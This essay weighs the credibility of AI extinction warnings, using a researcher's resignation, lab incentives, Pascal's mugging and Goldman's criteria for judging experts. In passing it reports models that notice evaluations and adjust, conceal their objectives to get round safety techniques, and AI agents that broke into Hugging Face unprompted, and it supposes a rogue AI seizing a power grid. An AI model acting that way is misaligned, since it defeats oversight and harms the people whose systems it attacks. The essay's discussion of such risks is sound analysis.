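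Speakers' interests also favour some warnings over others. A lab gains most from saying that the technology is immensely dangerous and that the lab is the right company to handle it. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's founders took this line with investors, presenting the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but accuses the company of "tractability washing", meaning that a safety-minded company that builds AI makes doing so look acceptable for everybody. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to align a superintelligence fits badly with the claim that it is the right company to handle AI, so his employer's interests do not explain the admission well.

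A speaker can regain some credibility by giving something up to make the warning. The sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to make it, and economists call such an act a costly signal. The sacrifice has to exceed what an insincere person could expect to gain, so even a large one is not evidence of sincerity if it brings a larger benefit.

### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

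Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned their stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Scott Alexander supposes, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that he gave up millions of dollars. His departure is strong evidence that he wasn't trying to profit by advertising Anthropic, since he would have done better to wait two months.

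Other facts weaken the signal. He still owns shares in OpenAI, the other company he accuses. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford in November 2026 why he hadn't given them up, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro." He agreed that it was "blood money" and that giving it up would help him take the moral high ground, but said he would donate it only if he thought that would change anything. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports him saying that the financial cost of leaving Anthropic barely entered into his decision. That may be admirable, but a financial loss he hardly noticed is a poor test of his sincerity, and the OpenAI shares may be one reason he hardly noticed it. He also told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab, so the harm to his career could prove temporary.

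Whether Coxon's OpenAI shares gave him an interest in posting his warnings depends on the disputed question of what such warnings do. He stood to gain if they advertise AI, and to lose if they bring regulation and delay. Within days of his thread, Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, and gave growing concern about safety as the main reason. That favours the second possibility, although Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned.

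Coxon also gained a huge audience and gave interviews to *Wired*, Axios and CBS News. Alex Kantrowitz writes in his newsletter Big Technology that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though he doesn't think this invalidates what they say. Coxon's sincerity should be judged by the audience he could have expected when he posted. Few resignations attract worldwide attention, and a 27-year-old pretraining researcher could hardly have relied on it. People who resign after him have a better idea of what they might gain, so their resignations are slightly weaker evidence of sincerity. One of them is Robert O'Callahan, who worked on AI chips at Google and resigned because he thought AI was progressing too fast, as thezvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

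Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is a clearer case than Coxon's of someone risking money to speak freely. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten. Coxon would have lost his unvested stock even if he had left in silence.

Neither man's sacrifice can show that the danger is real. Suppose people in Coxon's position would come to believe in a grave danger 60 per cent of the time if it existed and 40 per cent of the time if it did not, because their colleagues already believe in it. Then even complete proof of his sincerity would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and a listener who began by giving the danger a 10 per cent probability should raise it to about 14 per cent. Giving away every share he owns would not make him better informed. His sacrifice is stronger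 support for his report of what colleagues told him in private, because the reliability of that report depends mostly on his honesty.

### Which way money and status pull

Executives have the largest interests at stake, and warnings can both serve and harm those interests. Alarm can attract recruits and give a company a reputation for care, but it can also make enemies in government. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in public procurement and unfavorable visa decisions for its staff. The fear has some basis, since Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. But that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not predictions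 of doom, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

In the same filing Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks of all kinds took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic's warning is weak evidence of either candour or salesmanship, because companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares. Jay Ritter, who studies such sales at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

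The shares then rose 17 per cent above their offer price on 19 November. The danger may have impressed buyers, or they may have ignored it. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) suggests they might ignore it because they make money if the warnings are wrong, and no one will be alive to suffer the loss if the warnings are right. A share price can therefore hardly reflect the risk of extinction, although it can reflect the risk of regulation.

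The executives' histories are more informative, because these men voiced the fear before they had a product to sell. Astral Codex Ten documents that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in it. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The fear may still have helped them build a product later. Jacobin points out that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. Capital Brief recalls Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

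Employees have reasons to keep quiet, because they own stock and depend on their colleagues' goodwill. When the research group Palisade published interviews about existential risk, most of the people who spoke had already left their labs. thezvi blames cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic, and argues that companies would not discourage such talk if it were marketing. That is a fair point, but the staff would be just as silent if a company wanted only its executives to sound the alarm, in careful language. Safety researchers such as Hubinger also have an incentive to sound the alarm, because their work matters more if the danger is great.

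Akash writes in *Akash's Shortform* that many people in AI safety want to work at an AI lab some day, for the influence, salary and prestige, and believe that criticising the labs would end their chances. The labs and the funder Open Philanthropy also control a very large share of the field's money. These pressures favour general warnings about AI over accusations against particular companies. Coxon went against these pressures when he said that neither company was acting responsibly, although he also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

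Academics depend less on the labs, so their agreement with the warnings is stronger evidence. Astral Codex Ten says that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton is an awkward example because he worked at Google until 2023. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Professors also care about status, and it is hard to say whether this makes them more or less likely to give warnings. When Bengio says that he regrets his life's work, some listeners will hear remorse and others a boast about its importance.

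The influence of campaigners who warn of extinction depends on the public taking the risk seriously. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but after Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came through a meeting he had arranged with one, and they asked him how much time they had. However, his co-author Yudkowsky was writing about AI as a catastrophic risk in 2008, and even Notes from the Circus concedes that this was before the present companies existed. Campaigners on other issues have the opposite interest, because headlines about extinction take space from the copyright theft that Jones wants readers to notice and the social effects that the AI Now Institute studies. Calling the warnings a distraction therefore serves the interests of the campaigners who do so.

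### Interests on the other side

Kantrowitz thinks the warnings' results refute the theory that they are a sales tactic. The researchers' warnings led politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the labs needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote in Big Technology. He also thought the episode could hurt both labs' plans to sell shares, and so far he has been half right, since OpenAI postponed its sale but Anthropic's went well. The warnings could still have been meant as marketing, because companies do run campaigns that backfire. But if executives wanted only sales, it is hard to see why they would carry on once the hearings began.

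People who dismiss the danger also have interests. Huang's company sells the chips that labs use to train their models, so he stands to lose more than almost anyone from a slowdown. Fat Tail Daily reports that he called the mood behind appeals for a slowdown "Doomerism". His interest doesn't make him wrong any more than Amodei's does. But a listener who discounts Amodei because of his stake in Anthropic, then quotes Huang against him, applies the rule to only one of them. Applying it to both means discounting both men's testimony, which leaves the listener roughly where they started.

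A speaker's motive does not refute an argument that others can check. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Outside researchers with access to the models can test that, and their results won't depend on who profits from the claim. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that figures such as the extinction percentages can be neither confirmed nor refuted. If she is right, a listener who accepts Hubinger's ten per cent is relying on Hubinger, and it is fair to ask about his interests.

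## The argument that the stakes matter more than the tone

A listener who trusts the warners less because they know little biology and have money at stake still has to decide whether anyone should act on their warnings. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) thinks people often demand too much proof before they act. He starts from the safety rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he offers his title as a slogan for this rule. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too has an interest in the answer.

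People can mishandle a warning by ignoring a real danger or by investigating an imaginary one, and the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Price illustrates this with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack victims because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both settings, the conclusion that would do more harm if wrong needs more evidence. Wrongly ignoring a threat to all of humanity would do far more harm than wrongly investigating one, so it should take less evidence to justify investigating a warning than to justify dismissing it.

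Hospitals and airlines turn this principle into checklists for familiar dangers. For new dangers, Price can offer only rules of thumb. These say that people should listen to experts, as far as they can identify them, expect to hear things they dislike, and treat their own contempt for the messenger as a danger sign. People whose plans the warning threatens may also attack the messenger's character, so a good procedure disregards character "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

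His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

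Boisjoly's phrase would strike many listeners as grandiose, and he was right. But he also said which part would fail and under what conditions, and the remedy was to wait for a warmer day. Hinton and Coxon offer nothing so specific. Price admits that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear, since they had designed the system themselves, and that NASA had committees to hear them, while AI had no such institutions when he wrote. He thinks the difference in stakes matters more, seven lives against eight billion. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

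### The burden on people who dismiss the danger

Price was responding to *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Price and Connelly (2023) had already criticised the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, an earlier version of the essay. Price argues that the journal's editors can't have had the expertise to overrule researchers such as Stuart Russell, least of all with the certainty that a risk of this size demands. The editors also questioned the researchers' motives. He calls this kind of dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

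He is nearly as critical of AI experts who dismiss the danger. He accepts that major figures hold both views, but thinks listeners should be sceptical of overly dismissive experts, even those who know the field. He asks whether these experts have honestly estimated the chance that they are wrong and compared it with the certainty they would need to dismiss the danger.

That is a fair question to ask someone who wants to halt all work on the problem, but it is less fair as a reason to disbelieve an expert who only thinks the risk is small. The harm of convicting an innocent person is a reason for a jury to demand strong proof, but it doesn't make the defendant more likely to be innocent. Similarly, the harm of ignoring a real catastrophe is a reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't make that probability any larger. Someone can therefore accept a sceptic's low estimate and still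 want precautions.

The editors also complained that talk of doom takes attention away from present harms. Price replies that regulators can care about both. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the complaint premise by premise. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but readers can check this reasoning without trusting him. Price concedes, though, that time and money are finite, and his slogan doesn't settle how much of either the danger deserves.

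### What a heavily discounted warning is still worth

A simple rule from the study of risk is that a precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than p × r × L, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the precaution would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

As an illustration, suppose a listener finds Hubinger so grandiose that they cut his 10 per cent estimate a hundredfold, to 0.1 per cent, and that some precaution would remove one hundredth of the risk. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected saving is 0.001 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80,000 lives. Even after the listener discounts the warning by 99 per cent, a precaution that only slightly reduces the risk still looks valuable.

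In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what reducing the risk is worth in money. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He notes that the United States gave up roughly 4 per cent of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he models, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

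His valuation also shows that saving the 80,000 lives doesn't justify every precaution. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, removing one hundredth of the danger is worth $100 to each American. That would pay for a great deal of research, but a precaution that costs $1,000 a head would cost more than it is worth. Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. His baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and nobody has data to check that guess. Experts who warn of catastrophe talk a lot about p, its probability, and very little about r, how much a precaution would reduce it. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he makes the danger sound worse, but he also makes it harder to say how much spending would reduce it.

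### Claims large enough to win any sum

In that example, the number of lives at stake made up for a heavy discount, which ought to worry anyone who uses the rule. If a large enough loss can always make up for a small probability, whoever makes the biggest claim wins the argument, and experts are rewarded for being grandiose.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces the name to a blog post by Yudkowsky. Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magical powers and will repay the favour. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days by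 giving up one, and he hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces the magic with human extinction. A stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that the price of one more pint would keep a vaccine plant running. The descendant gives this a chance of one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so giving the stranger the money saves an expected ten lives. Worse, every action, even choosing between two grocery shops, has some tiny chance of causing or preventing extinction, so he can never again act for an ordinary reason.

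Serious people make similar calculations. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls objecting in 2000 to colleagues who found it reassuring that a collider experiment had at most a 2 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth. He was right to object, because multiplying that limit by the world's population still gave up to about 100,000 expected deaths. He now uses the same method to argue for research into physics beyond quantum theory, because a discovery there might transform AI and he thinks humans should make it first. He adds that his case might hold even if his probabilities were a thousand times too high. But a government could not afford to fund every proposal justified this way.

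Price answers that the stated probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise complains that people hear "nonzero" as "very small" when he means near 10 per cent. This reply relies on the numbers that a sceptical listener distrusts, but it holds even if the listener discounts them heavily. After the hundredfold cut, the probability is still 0.1 per cent, which is ten trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger.

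It also helps to count only people who are alive today. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a calculation in which Bostrom, allowing for 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, values a tiny reduction in existential risk above billions of lives today. With L fixed at 8 billion, the mugger's odds are worth less than a millionth of a life, which is too little to justify paying him. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. They say arguments from the far future go too far, because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. So the case for taking AI warnings seriously doesn't need the enormous numbers that make it sound like a mugging.

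Other philosophers would change how people use the expected value calculation. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculation. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes an alternative to maximising expected value that compares each option's whole range of outcomes, so that a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff need not determine the choice.

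Kent proposes that before acting on such a calculation, people should at least be confident of a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, and should have looked for other hypotheses that score as high or higher. AI fails the first test if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability. Kent also admits that he can't yet answer all the questions about his proposal. A looser standard would do more good. Under it, a claim would deserve investigation if there were some reason beyond the speaker's word to take it seriously. Unlike the claim of the stranger in the pub, who offers only his story, the extinction warnings meet this standard because the systems exist, outsiders can test how they behave, and informed people disagree about where they are heading.

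### What precautions cost

Investigating a danger usually requires little sacrifice, but stopping the technology requires much more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) unexpectedly sides with the people who would bear that loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, people alive today would gain on average as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeded 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone at once. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

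*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30 per cent a year, and finds that society should develop it only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. The conclusions differ largely because each side expects a different gain. Extra income matters less as people get richer, but 1,360 more years of life might not lose value in the same way. A listener could accept Hubinger's ten per cent without discounting it and still reach either conclusion.

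In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström uses a different comparison, in which a taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger's whole family. No sane passenger would agree. But the passenger loses only five minutes by waiting, whereas Bostrom's patient would eventually die. Bostrom's calculation also has the ugly implication that killing 97 per cent of people now would be justified if the rest could then live for 1,400 years. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that it leaves out other important factors affecting the best timing.

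Bostrom's daily death toll can still go into the expected-loss rule. Suppose a superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, an assumption that favours his argument. A one-year pause would then mean 62 million deaths that could have been prevented. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it removed more than about 8 per cent of that risk, which is at least conceivable. At 0.1 per cent it couldn't, because even removing the whole risk would save only 8 million expected lives. So discounting the risk a hundredfold for tone makes little difference to the case for research but could destroy the case for a pause. Bostrom also thinks badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

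*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories of that year's statement really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, industry leaders should shut down their data centres at once. This is a good challenge to an executive who names a high probability and keeps building. It does not apply to a listener who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent and wants someone to investigate, because a small chance of catastrophe can create a duty to investigate, while a duty to stop requires a larger chance and some reason to think that stopping would work.

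Warnings also use up attention. Emergency staff have to examine the next patient however many false alarms came before, but newspaper readers can ignore the next warning. Suppose a warning has a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, and that if it proves false, people become 1 per cent less likely to heed a later warning that has a 10 per cent chance. If the two dangers are equally large and equally preventable, the loss of attention (0.999 × 0.01 × 0.1) almost cancels out the benefit of the first warning (0.001). Raising the stakes of both dangers equally doesn't change this result, because the loss and the benefit grow in proportion. Price's slogan leaves out this loss of attention.

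A false alarm probably does less harm when the warner asks for tests or research than when they demand that people change their lives. The harm also depends on what the audience counts as a false alarm. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hubinger's forecast will have been no more wrong than a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain on a dry day, but many people will still call it a false alarm.

### When tone is evidence

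Price would disregard attacks on the messenger unless they bear on the credibility of the advice, and whether they do depends on what the listener can check. If the listener can examine the argument, rejecting it for its tone is a fallacy. Boisjoly's evidence about cold seals, for example, was equally good however he delivered it.

Most listeners can't check Hubinger's ten per cent, so they can fairly treat his manner as evidence. It counts against him if people who are wrong about such things adopt that manner more often than people who are right. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way when he tells the mugger that his conduct "has not inspired me with confidence in your honesty". The relevant signs are those of careless thinking, such as certainty without reasons or a refusal to say how the harm would come about. Hinton's first answer to Derbyshire, that it wasn't worth speculating about how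 AI could kill everyone, counts slightly against his estimate. How alarming his claim was does not count against it, since softer words would have stated it inaccurately.

Tone alone could hardly justify cutting the probability that a warning is correct from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. For that, mistaken warners would have to sound grandiose more than a hundred times as often as correct ones.

Deciding that a speaker is unreliable is a reason to set aside their estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A broken thermometer that reads 40 degrees is evidence of neither fever nor good health. Price notes that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The shuttle's managers and engineers gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand, and it would have been a mistake to settle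 the matter by picking the smaller figure.

When people are unsure which probability is right, the rule is to average the candidates, weighting each by how plausible they find it, and high figures can dominate that average. Suppose a listener is 90 per cent sure that Hubinger's figure is nonsense and that the true risk is one in a million, but allows a 10 per cent chance that he is right. The listener's overall probability of extinction is then about 1 per cent. To get it much lower, the listener needs a reason to be surer that Hubinger is wrong. Unless his manner is very strong evidence of error, that reason has to come from arguments about AI itself, such as Newport's doubts about agents built on language models.

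## The argument for discounting some parts of a warning and not others

A listener who gives Hubinger's ten per cent no weight can still believe much of what he and Coxon said. Several commentators reached similarly mixed verdicts in September 2026. In Big Technology, Kantrowitz rejects the only two opinions he says were reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that anyone who says so is marketing AI. He argues that the percentages are guesswork and that listeners shouldn't mistake the speakers' confidence for knowledge. But he accepts that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid, and he thinks it "would be unwise to discount these fears completely", since hundreds of agents had already worked together to break into Hugging Face.

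In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but he called the thread a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on dangerous thinking at two leading labs. A day later, Marcus added that Coxon is in a position to speak to some of his claims, that others lie outside his expertise, and that the media too rarely distinguish between them.

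Marshall was suspicious at first. In Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm*, he wrote that many observers had long taken talk of extinction as part of the industry's hype, but that this warning "seems different". In his next post there, he dismissed the probabilities but also criticised left-leaning sceptics who reflexively answered that the labs were just trying to scare people. He thinks warnings made in good faith do establish that developers are rapidly advancing a technology that acts faster than any human and often does things they didn't intend. He asks readers to imagine a rogue system that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. People would probably get the grid back, but the damage could be catastrophic, and readers can consider how likely this scenario is without having a view on extinction.

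### The claims inside one warning

Coxon's thread and interviews, together with Hubinger's reply, contain claims about what models did in tests, what colleagues privately believe, how fast capabilities will grow, whether AI could take control, whether everyone would die, and what governments should do. The two men are much better placed to know some of these things than the rest.

Coxon is a good witness to some of what models do in tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he said that models now notice when they are being evaluated and take it into account, and that he routinely saw this in his work. He is a weaker witness to the Hugging Face attack, because he had already moved to Anthropic when OpenAI's agents carried it out. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders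 Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that the agents acted "entirely of their own accord". Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) describes a model that broke in while working on a task people had given it. Nobody told it to attack, but Coxon's phrase suggests it had a motive of its own, which the incident doesn't establish. Listeners don't have to rely on him here, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such incidents.

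Coxon is best placed to report what his colleagues believe. He told *Wired* that he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic. Hubinger backed him, as did Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who wrote that it "was literally my day job to think about how to stop that". But Coxon overstated how widely the fear is shared. "The people building AI" suggests nearly all of them, yet in the same thread he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A listener can believe that many researchers have this fear and discount the suggestion that they all do.

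Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly is mostly an inference, though it too sounds like testimony. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He argued that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Stanciuc likewise points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake. Anyone who understands competition between companies can assess Coxon's argument about as well as he can.

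Lab employees have a real but limited advantage in judging the speed of progress. They see new models early, so they know how much the latest one improved on the last, but not how long the improvement will continue. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. That scenario depends on AI systems learning to build better AI systems, which Kantrowitz describes as a research goal and not an inevitability. Newport thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away.

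Whether AI could take control depends on two questions. The first is whether its makers know how to keep it under control. Insiders deserve a serious hearing on this because they are describing the limits of their own science. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for a superintelligence. According to Infostart, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that developers grow these systems more than they design them, that training results sometimes surprise them, and that the further machines surpass people, the harder it becomes to find out what they can do. The second question is whether a system that escaped control could seize power and keep it. That depends partly on the armies, utilities and security teams that would resist it, and neither man is an authority on those.

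Whether everyone would then die is mostly a question for other fields, so AI experts' opinions on it deserve little more weight than those of any other well-read person.

What governments should do depends on all the other claims and on how much risk people are willing to accept. According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, Coxon told CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to enforce a reasonable pace, but feel they have to hurry because others would be less careful. This is credible as a report of what colleagues want. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the signatories of the July letter about pacing AI included chief scientists and co-founders of the labs. But Marshall notes that an agreement would also need China, and AI researchers have no special insight into whether China would join. Insiders who agree about the danger can also disagree about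 the remedy. Pachocki even sees a case for continuing to build quickly, because defenders may need advanced AI to protect infrastructure from other AI.

Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A commentator in Fortune (2026) still found his message less valuable than it could have been, because he appealed mainly to fellow researchers.

### Five ways for a novice to judge an expert

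So far this division relies on a rough sense of what each speaker could have observed. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, offers a more systematic method. He asks how novices can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival when they can't judge the subject for themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence they could use:

1. the arguments that the rivals put forward and their replies to each other
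2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
4. the rivals' interests and biases
5. their track records

A reader who knows nothing about AI might want to know whether many researchers at the labs fear that AI could kill everyone, and whether the chance that it will do so within a decade is above 10 per cent, as Hubinger thinks.

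#### Arguments

An argument can persuade a novice directly if the novice can see that its premises are true and support its conclusion. Goldman thinks this is difficult when the premises are technical. But a novice can also watch two experts argue and infer who knows more. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never rebuts those answers, the first probably has better information or better methods. A novice can reasonably infer this without being able to assess any of the answers.

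Goldman is much more cautious about quick, smooth answers. They may show that an expert has already thought about an objection, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers demeanour an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the courts. Marcus writes about AI for a living, while Coxon had barely any online presence before September, so if Marcus sounds more fluent, that is hardly evidence that he is right.

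The sceptics have one clear point from the exchange, because when Marcus wrote, Coxon had not answered his question about how a takeover would lead to every human's death. The exchange about speed is harder to judge. The labs expect their models to work out how to build a superintelligence by programming better versions of themselves. Newport thinks this sidesteps the problem, but a novice can't tell whether it is an evasion or a workable plan. Goldman's method also works best when rivals have to answer each other, but in September they mostly posted and gave interviews separately, so anyone could ignore an awkward question.

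#### Agreement

The number of experts who agree matters less than how they came to agree. Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' belief in it. The evidence from both together is

P(X given H) / P(X given not-H) × P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H).

The first fraction is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1 divided by 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is still 1. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

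Agreement among researchers can be much stronger evidence when they reached it independently. Suppose again that a researcher is 1.5 times as likely to fear extinction if the danger is real as if it is not, so that one researcher's fear raises the chance that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. Ten researchers who reached the same fear independently would raise it to about 86 per cent, but if nine of them copied the first, it would stay at about 14 per cent. If the nine had each examined the first one's reasons a little, so that each would agree 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent if it were not, the chance would be about 32 per cent. Counting researchers who looked into the matter and were not afraid would lower all these figures.

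The warnings are probably less independent than the number of people giving them would suggest. Coxon spent his early adulthood among London's "rationalists", according to the Hindustan Times, and took advice from members of the AI safety community once he had decided to leave. The nonprofits that spread his posts had been saying similar things for years, so their support brought him attention but added little new evidence. Pachocki's warning came earlier and from a rival lab, so he can't have been echoing Coxon, but he could have taken his ideas from the same sources. He also called for "extreme caution" without endorsing Hubinger's figure.

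A researcher who picked up the fear from a colleague is still afraid, so agreement among researchers is clear evidence that many of them fear a catastrophe. Coxon, Hubinger and Turner have between them worked at three of the leading labs, and their accounts of what people there think are more like reports from separate eyewitnesses. The agreement is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because opinions copied from colleagues are not independent judgments.

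#### Appraisals and credentials

Credentials are clear evidence of expertise on narrow matters. Anthropic put Hubinger in charge of alignment science, and two labs hired Coxon to work on pretraining, so people who know that work judged them good at it. Marcus calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, given his two years on a technical team at OpenAI. But there are no qualifications in predicting human extinction, so no credential supports the ten per cent figure.

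Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners take to be the field's basic facts and methods. If the examiners are wrong, the qualification may only show that the candidate shares their mistake. He mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

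#### Interests and biases

Interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to discover. Goldman cites research which found that 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Checking for interests is most useful when only one side has a stake. A novice can use it to largely rule out that Coxon is trying to raise the value of Anthropic's shares, but not to choose between Amodei and Huang, who both stand to gain or lose a great deal.

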